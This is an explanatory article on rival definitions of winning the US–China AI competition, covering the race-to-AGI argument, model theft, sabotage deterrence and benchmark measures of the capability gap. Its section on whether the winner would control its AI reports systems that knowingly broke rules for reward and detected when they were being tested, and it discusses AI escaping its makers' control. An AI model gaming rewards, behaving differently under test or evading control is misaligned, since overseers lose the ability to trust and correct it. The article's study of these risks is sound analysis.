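# What counts as winning the US–China AI competition: the rival definitions

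## What a definition of winning has to specify

Since about 2017, American politicians, generals and executives have described the competition with China to develop and use artificial intelligence as a race, and most of them say the United States must win it. On September 13, 2026, a reporter asked President Donald Trump whether the AI industry should slow down, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed the day before. Trump replied that the United States was ahead of China and should stay ahead "because whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*, 2026).

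Trump did not say what winning AI means. It could mean that a company builds the first machine with the mental range of a human, that most of the world has bought a country's chips and software, or that an army fights better because it has AI. One country could achieve some of these while its rival achieves the others. Michael Froman, president of the Council on Foreign Relations, a US think tank, wrote in *China, the United States, and the AI Race* in October 2025 that the American lead might depend on how one defines the competition. He noted that the best American model had beaten the best Chinese one on almost every test in a US government comparison, but that Chinese factories had installed about 295,000 industrial robots in 2024, while American factories had installed about 34,000.

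### The competitors and their vocabulary

Private companies build most American AI. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind develop the best-known models, and Nvidia is the best-known designer of the chips that run them. The heads of these and other technology companies have easy access to President Trump. Many of them had lunch with him on September 29, 2026, according to The New Indian Express' *Trump touts AI self-regulation at tech leaders meet* (2026). David Sacks has been one of the officials most explicit about what winning means. A technology investor, he was Trump's "czar" for AI and cryptocurrency in 2025 and now co-chairs a White House advisory council on science and technology.

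In China, President Xi Jinping and the Communist Party set the direction, and the State Council, the country's cabinet, issues the national plans. But local governments provided two-thirds of China's science and technology funding in 2022, as Williams noted in *Winning the Defining Contest* (2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba, Zhipu and Moonshot are among the main model developers, and Huawei makes AI chips.

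These companies compete to build frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Training one takes compute, the chips and data centers used to train and run AI. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the competition, ranks compute as the most important ingredient in AI development. Chips are also the bottom layer of the AI stack, followed by data centers and cloud services, then models, then applications. Some developers, including many in China, release open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Others keep their models on their own servers and charge for access.

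Washington's main instrument against China has been export controls, which limit the AI chips and chipmaking machines that companies may sell there. Chinese developers can make up for part of the chip shortage by distillation, training a model on the outputs of a stronger one to copy its abilities. Economists and strategists use the term diffusion for the spread of a technology through firms, government and households.

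Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI with roughly the full range of human cognitive abilities, but definitions differ considerably. Williams describes a system that rivals or surpasses human intelligence. Froman adds that it would improve itself and carry out real knowledge work. Kahl and Mitre, in *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think*, describe an AI that could outthink the smartest humans, so a system that only rivaled an ordinary person would meet Williams's definition but not theirs. Superintelligence usually means a more distant kind of AI that far exceeds the best humans in almost every field. Trump has made the term ambiguous. After Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House announced that both leaders would use "super intelligence" as the name for AI in general (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

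### How the race entered American policy

The idea of a US–China AI race began with a 2017 State Council plan to make China a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defense circles took notice at once, according to Transformer's history of the idea, *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. Companies soon began using the alarm to make their case. Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook told the Senate in 2018 that restrictions on technologies such as facial recognition would leave American firms behind Chinese ones. Defense contractors made a similar case for military AI, and the Pentagon's budget request for AI rose from roughly $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2021 a federal commission under Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked for more research money and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment.

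The Biden administration imposed its first broad controls on advanced chips in October 2022. ChatGPT came out a month later, and Williams dates the present era of the competition from those two events. Transformer reports that key officials in the administration grew worried about AGI. It became a popular view in Washington that AGI was near, that it would arrive suddenly, and that the first country to have it would gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to dominate all rivals. On that view, winning meant reaching AGI before China, and denying China chips was the obvious way to do it. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, brought the argument to many readers in his 2024 essay "Situational Awareness".

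Trump kept the goal of winning the AI race but changed what winning meant. In January 2025 he revoked Biden's executive order on AI, on the same day that DeepSeek released R1, a Chinese model that rivaled the leading American ones. Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, bought a full-page ad in *The Washington Post* to tell Trump that "America Must Win the AI War". Trump soon signed an order to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", which *The Real AI Race* in Foreign Affairs cites as a sign of the mood in Washington. But several of Trump's advisers did not believe that AGI was near. For Sacks, winning meant that the world ran on American technology, and he argued that it was better for Chinese AI to run on American chips than on Chinese ones. An American chip in a Chinese data center is therefore a loss under the Biden officials' definition but closer to a success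 under Sacks's.

Transformer attributes much of this history to companies that wanted contracts, looser regulation or investment. The article's record of contracts and lobbying supports the claim that they profited from the story. Whether the story is true is another matter, since an interested party can be right. (Transformer has a connection of its own: its main funder, a foundation formerly called Open Philanthropy, appears in the article among the groups that shaped Biden's policy.)

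In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, whose full title begins "Winning the Race". The introduction says that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI, and that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global AI standards" and gain broad economic and military benefits. It compares the contest to the space race.

The White House's *AI Action Plan* lists several goals that could define winning. America should have the largest AI ecosystem and the most powerful systems, lead the world in applying them, and make its technology the global gold standard. The introduction, which states the purpose of the race, gives no figure or deadline. The promised benefits also differ slightly between the plan, which lists military benefits, and its White House web page, which lists "security benefits".

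The White House ordered measurements that officials could turn into numbers but, oddly, named no level at which the United States would have won. It told the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies to keep comparing how far American and rival security services had adopted AI. It asked the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body in the Commerce Department, to assess the capabilities of American and adversary systems and the adoption of foreign ones. It also wanted to know how much AI raises productivity at realistic tasks.

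### The parts of a victory criterion

A claim that someone is winning needs a victory criterion behind it. A complete one has four parts:

- The quantity: what one measures, and in what unit.
- The threshold: the level, or the margin over the rival, that counts as winning.
- The date: when one takes the measurement, or how long the lead has to last.
- The reason: why reaching the threshold matters, that is, what good comes of it or what harm it prevents.

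The Moon landing goal had all four. In 1961 President Kennedy proposed to land a man on the Moon and bring him back safely by the end of the decade. One landing was enough, and the reason was to show the world that the American system could outdo the Soviet one. The sentence about the largest ecosystem is less complete. Its quantity has no unit, and counts of users, developers, sales or chips could each put a different country on top. Its threshold is any margin over the rival, and it has no date. Its reason is standards and benefits. Trump's remark in September 2026 lacks even a reason, because it explains the importance of winning by saying that the winner wins. Sacks had come closer to a full definition in June 2025, when he said that the United States would have lost if Huawei held 80 percent of the market in five years, as the trade publication CIO Dive reported.

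The reason is the easiest part to leave out, but the other three parts depend on it. Few people care about market share or test scores for their own sake; most care because they expect them to bring security, income or influence. That expectation is an empirical claim that may be false, so a country can reach its target without getting the benefit it wanted.

Three tests bring out further differences between criteria.

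A definition of winning has to specify whether both sides can win. On September 29, 2026, Trump told an audience at the White House that there would be a winner and a loser and no second place, according to the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ in *Трамп заявил, что США и Китай ведут гонку за лидерство* (2026). Five days earlier, also at the White House, Xi had called for "healthy" competition and spoken of a shared responsibility to manage AI for good, as Ruberry reported in *Xi calls for ‘healthy’ competition between China and US* (2026). In between, the two governments agreed to set up a channel for handling AI-related incidents, CBS News reported, so in practice Washington treats at least part of the matter as a common problem. Which leader is right depends on the criterion, because only one country can be first to build something or hold most of a market, but both can have faster productivity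 growth.

A definition of winning has to specify whether a win can be reversed. The first Moon landing will always be on record, but whatever influence it brought could fade. Froman raises the same issue about AGI: if one country gets there six months before the other, what happens in those six months to put it in a categorically different position? People who believe in a decisive strategic advantage think a great deal could happen. Someone who answers "not much" sees the win as little more than a record.

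A definition of winning has to specify whether the competition has an end. Contributors to Lawfare, a journal of law and national security, argue that the race metaphor suited the space race, which had a clear endpoint in the Moon landing, but does not suit AI, which has none. The writer Dan Wang, in a passage that the Lowy Institute quotes, prefers to speak of winning "the AI future", because the contest has no clear end and no medal for first place. Even Anthropic, which wants the United States and its allies well ahead of China, warns that the word "race" gives a false impression of a finish line. It describes a continuing contest for advantage instead, and hopes for a lead of 12 to 24 months in frontier capabilities by 2028. That goal specifies a quantity, a threshold and a date, but not what should happen after 2028.

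A definition can pass one test and fail another. A target for market share in 2030 has an end point, but the country that reaches it can lose the market again by 2035.

### Relative and absolute gains

Scholars of international relations distinguish absolute gains, which leave a country better off than before, from relative gains, which leave it better off compared with a rival. The two can favor opposite policies. Suppose the American and Chinese economies both stand at 100, and the US government must choose between allowing free sales of AI technology and restricting them. With free sales, American output rises to 130 and Chinese output to 125. With restrictions, American output rises to 115 and Chinese output stays at 100. Free sales therefore produce the larger absolute gain for the US, 30 rather than 15, while restrictions produce the larger lead over China, 15 rather than 5.

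The choice between free sales and restrictions depends on how much the United States counts a Chinese gain as its own loss. If *w* is that weight, a policy's score is the American gain minus *w* times the Chinese gain. Free sales, which gain the United States 30 and China 25, score 30 − 25*w*. Restrictions, which gain the United States 15 and China nothing, score 15. Free sales score higher when *w* is below 0.6. Above that, restrictions do, even though they leave Americans poorer than free sales would.

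The numbers are invented, but real disputes about AI policy are often about the value of *w*. A high value makes sense when the rival can use its gains against you, as with weapons, but is hard to justify when a Chinese hospital diagnoses patients faster. Anthropic's target is relative, since a lead measured in months grows whether American developers speed up or Chinese developers slow down, and the company recommends measures of both kinds. The White House promises Americans both a "new golden age of human flourishing", an absolute gain, and global dominance, a relative one. It does not say which takes priority when the two conflict.

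### Three lists of what the countries are competing for

Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon policy chief, and Jim Mitre of the research institute RAND divide the competition into five races: to innovate, which they equate with the race for AGI; to integrate AI into the military and intelligence services; to integrate it into the economy while managing the disruption; to shape the global technology ecosystem; and a "race to the bottom" on safety, which both countries should avoid. They think the United States has a narrow lead in the first and is in a far more precarious position in the others.

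Anthropic divides the competition into four fronts: intelligence, domestic adoption, global distribution and resilience. Intelligence concerns who develops the most capable models, domestic adoption concerns who best integrates AI into business and government, and global distribution concerns whose AI stack the world economy runs on. Resilience means keeping political stability through the economic transition. According to CIO Dive, Sacks said at an Amazon event in June 2025 that winning means out-innovating the competition, building the most AI infrastructure and developing the biggest AI ecosystem.

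All three lists include better technology and wider use of it abroad. Kahl and Mitre and Anthropic also include adoption at home, which Sacks left out. Only Kahl and Mitre treat military use as a separate contest; Anthropic treats it mainly as a reason the frontier matters. Sacks treats infrastructure as a goal, while the others treat it as a means. None of the lists has rule-setting as a separate item. Kahl and Mitre include technical standards in the global ecosystem, while Anthropic and the White House treat influence over rules as a result of being ahead.

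Anthropic disagrees more sharply with Kahl and Mitre about priorities. It ranks intelligence first, arguing that model capability drives both geopolitical change and sales. Kahl and Mitre doubt that being first will be decisive, because near-equivalent models soon become widely available. They expect whoever uses the technology best to win. Anthropic sells frontier models, so its ranking puts its own business at the center of national strategy. That is a reason to check its argument carefully, but it doesn't make the argument wrong.

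Sorting the entries by what an observer would have to measure gives six criteria. Innovation splits into two, because reaching AGI first is a single event, while a lead in capability can come and go. Setting the rules is a separate criterion because a country could sell a great deal of AI while others write the laws for it. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said that the real threat to AI safety would be any other nation setting the global standard. Infrastructure counts as a means to the other goals, and safety and resilience affect how much harm the competition does, whoever is ahead.

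| Victory criterion | What it measures | A leading proponent |
|---|---|---|
| Reaching AGI or superintelligence first | Which country's developers are first to build a system that meets the definition | Leopold Aschenbrenner, who argues that the free world's survival is at stake |
| Leading on model capability | The gap between the best American and the best Chinese models, in test results or in months | Anthropic |
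| Supplying most of the world's AI | Each country's share of the chips, models and applications that the world uses | David Sacks |
| Gaining a military advantage | How much AI improves one side's armed forces and intelligence services compared with the other's | Alexandr Wang, who told Congress that the country quickest to bring new technology into war-fighting wins |
| Raising productivity at home | How much more an economy produces per hour of work because its firms and workers use AI | Dan Wang, who wants American companies and workers to make real use of the technology |
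| Setting the standards and rules | Whose technical standards and laws for AI other countries adopt | Scott Bessent |

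## Reaching AGI or superintelligence first

Under this criterion, a country wins if its developers are the first to build AGI or, in some versions, superintelligence. Any lead counts, even a day. There is no deadline, because the contest ends whenever someone succeeds. Proponents use this criterion because they expect the first country to gain lasting power over all the others.

### Rival definitions of AGI

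Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg, two founders of the lab that became Google DeepMind, set different thresholds for AGI. Hassabis defines it as a system with the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has proposed a hard test, which is to train a system only on what people knew in 1911 and see whether it can derive general relativity, the theory of gravity that Einstein completed in 1915. Kanchwala reports in *'It's Soon'* that in October 2026 Hassabis expected AGI in two to three years.

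On Shane Legg's scale, "minimal AGI" is an artificial agent that can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do. Full AGI covers the whole range of human thought, including feats such as developing new scientific theories and composing symphonies. The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"* summarizes an interview in which he expected full AGI three to six years after minimal AGI. Digg reported that in November 2026 he gave minimal AGI a provisional 65 percent chance of arriving before 2028. If an American company builds minimal AGI in 2027 and a Chinese company builds the first full AGI in 2031, both countries can claim to have reached AGI first.

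Some people think the race is already over. On September 8, 2026, after OpenAI unveiled its model GPT-6 Astra, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, declared that AGI had arrived (Revell, 2026, *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang declares 'AGI has arrived'*). Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (AGI Society, 2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test. Both run companies that gain from the claim. Legg thought the claim was premature (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*).

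If Huang and Brockman are right, the United States has won the race to AGI. But Washington gained no new power to dictate terms to Beijing that September, so either the announcement was premature or AGI as they define it is not what makes the race worth winning.

### Decisive strategic advantage and the case for racing

On the usual account, the race is worth winning because the winner would gain a decisive strategic advantage. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined this as an advantage, technological or otherwise, large enough to let its holder achieve "complete world domination". *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) quotes the passage. Such an advantage requires far more than being the most powerful country. From 1945 to 1949 the United States was the only country with nuclear weapons, but it did not stop the Soviet Union from building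 its own.

Aschenbrenner's essay "Situational Awareness" is the best-known argument that superintelligence would meet Bostrom's condition. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens and colleagues, 2025) summarizes its main steps. Aschenbrenner found it "strikingly plausible" that AGI would arrive by 2027. AI systems would then take over AI research, and progress would speed up so much that a lead of a few months could separate roughly human-level systems from vastly superhuman ones. The leader would use its advantage to develop superhuman hacking, billions of drones, and robot factories that could build thousands of interceptors for every enemy missile, and even a nuclear arsenal would then not protect the other side.

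Aschenbrenner proposed that, once it was clear the United States would win, Washington offer Beijing a deal rather than try to conquer China. The United States would stay out of China's affairs and share the peaceful benefits, and China would accept rules on safety and on the spread of the technology.

In its 2024 annual report, the US–China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. The Manhattan Project was a huge, secret, centralized effort to build the atomic bomb before an enemy did. But Dan Wang, whom the Lowy Institute quotes, expects Chinese labs to follow closely behind an American superintelligence, as the Soviet Union followed with the bomb. Sam Roggeveen, who runs the institute's security program, adds that being first clearly mattered in the Second World War, but that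 it is less clear how much coming second or third mattered in the Cold War.

The case for racing comes down to five premises:

1. There is an identifiable threshold, whether people call it AGI or superintelligence.
2. Crossing the threshold gives a decisive strategic advantage.
3. The follower cannot catch up, steal the result or wreck it in time.
4. The winner controls what it has built.
5. The rival is racing for the same thing.

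Two recent papers, one by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum and the other by Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), attack this argument in detail. The second, *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, warns that a country that races may be overtaken, start a war or lose control of its own AI. The papers share two authors, so their agreement is not independent support.

### Is there a threshold?

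There is no generally accepted test for AGI, and the proposed tests would give different dates for its arrival. The researchers Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage listed ten very different tasks and would treat success at eight of them as strong evidence of AGI. Scores can also depend heavily on how a test is run. On ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, Astra scored 62.7 percent in the standard set-up and 99.9 percent with software that preserved its reasoning from one request to the next, according to the AGI Society. The benchmark's makers say even a perfect score would not prove that a system is AGI.

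Outsiders may also be looking at the wrong model. In the same month, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. The proof came from an internal model more capable than Astra. A company or government could cross the threshold in secret, and its rival would not know that it had lost.

A defender of racing can reply that the threshold does not have to be a test score. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves allow that the target could be any AI powerful enough to give a decisive strategic advantage. This preserves the first premise but makes the second true by definition. Officials also could not tell where the threshold was until somebody had crossed it and begun to dominate the others. The most useful compromise is probably a milestone that developers can check for themselves, such as AI that does the whole job of AI research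 without human help, though whether reaching it would bring the advantage is an open question.

### Does crossing it give a decisive advantage?

Automated research is the strongest reason to think that a short lead could matter a great deal. Suppose two projects follow the same path three months apart. If human researchers double capability, on some scale, every year, the leader is only about 19 percent ahead. If AI researchers cut the doubling time to one month, the same three-month lead puts it ahead by a factor of eight.

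Amadori and colleagues say believers in this process expect a gap that can only grow. In the example, the absolute gap grows, but the leader stays eight times as capable as the follower while capability doubles every month, because the follower goes through the same doublings three months later. The ratio would grow only if progress kept accelerating or the leader held the follower back. Nobody knows whether either would happen. Returns to more computing power and data diminish, and each gain in research efficiency may be harder to find than the last.

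No one knows how large a capability gap would be decisive. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine AI development as a series of numbered capability levels. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. If AI improves in small steps, winning would require a large lead, not just reaching a particular level first.

Military power also depends partly on manufacturing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite work by Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, who think AI advances are rather unlikely to turn quickly into military dominance. An army needs large numbers of drones and other weapons, and robotics has progressed more slowly than software. The leader in AI would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, either by destroying every submarine and mobile launcher or by shooting down any missiles they fired. James Fearon, a political scientist whom Rendall and colleagues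 cite, argues that countermeasures could frustrate even a superintelligence.

David Sacks made a simpler objection in August 2025, reported in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario*, that five American companies were competing vigorously at the frontier and none had taken all the power. This counted against the idea that any small lead will keep growing. The evidence does not show what happens once AI does most of the research, and Sacks conceded that the situation could change. Rendall and colleagues think AI coding agents now do so much of the engineering that the feedback loop has arguably begun.

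### Can the follower catch up, steal or sabotage?

A follower usually spends less than the leader. It can read published research, hire the leader's staff or train its own model on the outputs of the leader's model, which is called distillation. The fastest way to catch up is to steal the leading model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The weights are stored in computer files, and anyone with those files and enough chips can run the model.

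The security framework that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use has five levels, and only the fifth is meant to withstand top-priority operations by the best-resourced states. In 2025, observers generally put AI companies at level two or three. Reaching level four or five would take more than a few months of quick fixes. This is a problem for the view that a lead of months would be decisive, because the security has to be in place before the lead is. The Manhattan Project also illustrates the risk, since Soviet spies passed on the design of its plutonium bomb and the first Soviet bomb was largely a copy.

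There are good reasons to think theft would do less damage than this, though none of them shows that the lead would survive it. AI may help companies find and fix their own security weaknesses faster than attackers can exploit them. A stolen model also falls behind as the original developer makes progress. If capability doubles every month, a model stolen a month ago is half as capable as the current one. And a country with fewer chips can run fewer copies of a stolen model, so its automated research will be slower.

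A rival that cannot steal the model may try to wreck it. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, proposes a system of deterrence based on this threat, called mutual assured AI malfunction by analogy with the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to build superintelligence, others would derail the project, first by covert sabotage, then by open cyberattack, and as a last resort by bombing the data centers. As long as each side expected this, neither would try.

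Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubt that such deterrence would last. Better algorithms and chips would keep shrinking the data centers needed, until there was no obvious target. Better cybersecurity would block milder attacks, leaving only missile strikes. Such deterrence also works only if leaders on both sides already believe that superintelligence would be decisive or catastrophic.

Rendall and colleagues think many leaders would dismiss that as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine an attack on a nuclear-armed country over something that looks harmless. But they think a leader who could see a rival's AI improving itself explosively might take the kind of risk the United States took in the Cuban missile crisis. So an attack becomes most likely when one side is about to win, which is when the third premise requires the rival to do nothing.

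### Would the winner control it?

The winner gets a decisive advantage only if the AI does what the winner wants, and researchers call the challenge of ensuring this the alignment problem. Developers train systems by rewarding behavior, which shows them what a system does but not why, and a system that behaves well in training may pursue something else when it has the chance. Rendall and colleagues point to recent systems that knowingly broke rules to get reward, and to others that could often detect when researchers were testing them. These cases show that developers do not yet reliably control weaker systems, though they don't prove that a superintelligence would turn on its makers.

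Aschenbrenner argued that the danger is a reason to race, because only a country with a "healthy lead" could give up part of it to work on safety. Others add that safety researchers need powerful models to study, and that such models could do much of the safety research themselves, so slowing down might improve safety less than it seems.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that the leader will give up some of its lead to work on safety. A leader who believes that a few months decide everything has a strong reason to keep all of them. Racing also leaves less time for safety work at each stage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reason that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study and use the models at each level of capability before more powerful ones replace them. The most time is lost during a burst of automated research, which is also when the lead is supposed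 to become decisive. The second and fourth premises are therefore in tension, because the faster AI improves itself, the larger the leader's advantage and the less likely the leader is to still control the AI.

Private companies are building advanced AI systems, so an American company with a decisive strategic advantage would have it over the American government too. Aschenbrenner feared that superintelligence would let China's rulers entrench totalitarian rule, but Rendall and colleagues reply that an American monopoly could do the same for a dictator in the United States.

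### Is the rival in the race?

The two critical papers cast doubt on the claim that China is racing to AGI. Whether it is depends on what its leaders want, and proponents of racing answer that Beijing could change its mind quickly, or conceal that it had. Aschenbrenner's warning was partly about the future, when China would be formidable if the Communist Party mobilized. This is a fair point, but it supports watching China closely and being ready to race more clearly than it supports racing now.

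Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple game to show why the rival's plans matter. They score four outcomes for each side, and only the order of the scores matters. The first column of figures gives the view of people who favor racing. The second lowers the score for a race between both sides because of the risks of war and loss of control. The third also lowers the score for racing alone because a decisive advantage is uncertain.

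| Outcome for the United States | Case for racing | With the dangers of a race | With doubts about the advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| It races and China does not | 4 | 4 | 3 |
| Neither races | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Both race | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| China races and it does not | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the first column, racing scores higher whatever China does, with 4 rather than 3 if China holds back and 2 rather than 0 if China races. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which both sides race and get 2 each when they could have had 3 by holding back. In the last column, racing scores the same as holding back if China holds back, and 1 rather than 0 if China races, so the scores alone give no reason to hold back.

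The case also depends on the claim that each side's choice affects the other's. If American racing convinces Beijing that it must race too, the United States scores 1 instead of 3. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum find that likely and call racing a potentially self-fulfilling prophecy. They take no position on how to respond to a rival that will race regardless, partly because human extinction could be much worse than a rival's victory. If it is, a race between both sides might belong at the bottom of the table.

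The argument for racing works only if all five premises are true. Someone who gives each premise an 80 percent chance, assuming the earlier ones hold, should give all five together about a 33 percent chance. A one-in-three chance of permanent domination by a rival would still justify a great deal of effort, but not treating the conclusion as obvious. The third premise also looks less than 80 percent likely.

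### Three months early, with a theft in the second

Suppose an American company reaches AGI on January 1, and a Chinese company would get there on its own on April 1. In mid-February, Chinese spies copy the American model's weights, and by March 1 the stolen model is running in Chinese data centers. It is then unclear which country won, even though the American company reached AGI first.

If winning means reaching AGI or superintelligence first, the United States won in this scenario. But the theft cut its lead from three months to about two weeks, the time it took to get the stolen model running. If capability doubles every month, the American advantage falls from a factor of eight to about 1.4. If capability doubles every year, the advantage falls from 19 percent to 3 percent.

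The value of arriving first then depends on what the leading side could do in January and February, when only it had AGI. Two months is too short to build robot factories and thousands of missile interceptors. It might be long enough for cyberattacks that cripple Chinese data centers or military command systems, if the model is good enough at hacking and an American president is willing to order an attack on a nuclear power that has not attacked first. Dan Wang doubts the whole idea because he thinks the monopoly will not last long enough to matter unless the advantage is decisive immediately.

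The theft would not make the two countries equal. If American companies have several times as many chips, they can run more AI researchers and begin to pull away again in March. Theft would leave that lead in chips intact, so anyone who takes the risk of theft seriously should care more about chips than about the date of arrival.

Safety gets worse in either case. The Americans no longer have a three-month lead to use for alignment work. The Chinese engineers are running a powerful system they did not train, and any monitoring the American company had built around the model remains in its own data centers.

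### The strategy that follows

According to Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, a government that accepts all five premises should avoid anything that slows its own frontier developers and try to slow its rival's. In practice, that means concentrating compute in one or a few very large projects, as the Commission's comparison suggests, and keeping research secret. It also means denying the rival chips, chipmaking machines and access to the best models. Releasing the weights of a leading model would make no sense under this criterion, since it would give the rival the technology the two countries are racing to develop.

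By that standard the United States has not behaved like a country in a race to AGI. Rendall and colleagues mention Washington's decision to allow some sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum noted in 2025 that governments were investing little in frontier systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many frontier models were open-weight.

Parts of the strategy also conflict with each other. Putting the compute in a few places makes the project faster and easier to guard, but it means a saboteur would have to hit only a few sites. Secrecy makes theft harder, but it keeps the public and outside safety researchers from seeing what the developers are doing. It may also lead a nervous rival to overestimate the project's progress and attack it when it is nowhere near success.

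This criterion can justify more risk than any other, because under it second place counts as total and permanent defeat. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang compare it to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red", and warn that officials who think this way might accept a substantial chance of losing control of AI to avoid falling behind. If second place means arriving only three months later, as Dan Wang expects, that risk is very hard to defend.

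### Why only this race has a finish line

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that a race needs a clearly defined end, and that "there is no GDP race". A country can lead in GDP this year and trail ten years from now, and the same is true of model capability, market share, military strength and influence over rules. A decisive strategic advantage would end the race because whoever has it can stop everyone else from catching up.

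Winning therefore means gaining a decisive advantage rather than just reaching AGI. Even then, the winner may not be safe, since its later, more powerful systems could still escape its control. If AGI doesn't give anyone the power to dominate, the competition continues, and the first country to reach it has a lead in capability that it then has to keep.

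## Leading on model capability

Under this criterion, a country is winning while its best models are more capable than its rival's. The lead can be large or small, and a country that reached AGI first could still lose the lead a year later.

scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, defines the gap as the time one country needs to develop the same capabilities as the other. Months make it possible to compare a lead in coding with a lead in mathematics, but somebody has to score the models first.

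### Scoring the models

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks, and a model's score is usually the share it gets right. FrontierMath, for example, tests expert-level mathematics. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored about 39 percent on the hardest tier in July 2026, while some OpenAI and Anthropic models came close to 90 percent, according to The Decoder. A single benchmark is easy to understand, but it covers one skill and developers can train for it. It may also contain mistakes. The research institute Epoch AI audited FrontierMath and corrected errors in 42 percent of the problems, according to backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*. Scores rose but the ranking stayed much the same, so the ranking was more reliable than the gaps between scores.

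Other rankings use votes. The website Arena shows people answers from two unnamed models, asks which is better, and converts the votes into ratings like those used in chess. A 400-point lead means odds of ten to one that users will prefer the higher-rated model. In July 2026, Kimi K3 had 1,679 points for front-end coding (building the part of a website that users see), and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had 1,631. That 48-point gap implies that users prefer Kimi K3 in about 57 percent of direct comparisons. The votes measure what people like, but most voters cannot tell whether a long proof is correct.

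The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one scale. A statistical model estimates how hard each benchmark is and how capable each AI model is, so Epoch can compare models tested on different benchmarks. Epoch sets the scale by assigning 130 points to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, and 150 to GPT-5, from 2025. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, a report by the think tank SCSP, uses the index to show that the US lead over China has both shrunk and grown. The best American model was about 26 points ahead of the best Chinese one in September 2023. DeepSeek-R1 cut the lead to about 3 points in January 2025, and by November it was back to about 9.

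### Converting points into months

The best score on the index has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, Epoch AI found. That was when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before they answer. Earlier models had improved by about 6 points a year. If the rate is steady, the conversion is simple:

gap in months = 12 × gap in points ÷ points gained per year

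If models improve by 14 points a year, a 7-point gap is a six-month lag. If progress doubles to 28 points a year, the same gap is a three-month lag, and the leader would then need a 14-point gap to stay six months ahead. A shorter lag therefore doesn't always mean that the follower's models are closer in ability. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger thezvi guessed that Kimi K3 was about six months behind, a shorter lag than before, "but the months are denser now".

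Epoch AI bases its own comparison of the two countries on release dates instead of a trend line. For each day, it takes the best Chinese score and finds the last day when the best American score was no higher, counting scores within one point as equal.

Kimi K3 came out on July 16, 2026, and scored 157.3. American models first passed that score on March 5, when OpenAI replaced a model that scored 156.2 with GPT-5.4 Pro, which scored 158.6. The gap was therefore a little over four months. The formula gives a similar gap, since Fable 5 was 5.1 points ahead of Kimi K3. Both estimates are approximate, because Kimi K3's score has a margin of error of about 2.5 points either way, or about two months.

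By September 1, neither country had beaten its own July record. The gap was still 5.1 points, but by the look-back method it had grown to nearly six months, because the lag grows by a day for every day without a better Chinese model. The lag is therefore shortest when measured on the day such a model is released.

### Estimates of the gap in 2026

The 2026 edition of Stanford University's annual AI Index states that the gap between American and Chinese models "has effectively closed", as Business Today (2026) reports. It measures the gap by the difference in Arena scores, according to Rogelberg (2026). The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's testing body, tests Chinese models on its own mix of public and private tests and identifies the American model with the most similar results. It found DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the US frontier, according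 to Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*. In July, CAISI (2026) matched Zhipu's GLM-5.2 with GPT-5.2 overall and with Claude Opus 4.6 in cyber operations.

| Who measured | Chinese models | Method | American lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | The best at each date, 2023 to 2025 | Index of many benchmarks | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
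| Stanford AI Index | The best in March 2026 | Arena users' votes | 2.7 percent |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | Public and private tests | About 8 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, June 2026 | CAISI's own set of tests | About 6 months overall, 4 in cyber |
| Calculated from Epoch AI's data | Kimi K3, July 2026 | Index of many benchmarks | 5 points, or a little over 4 months |

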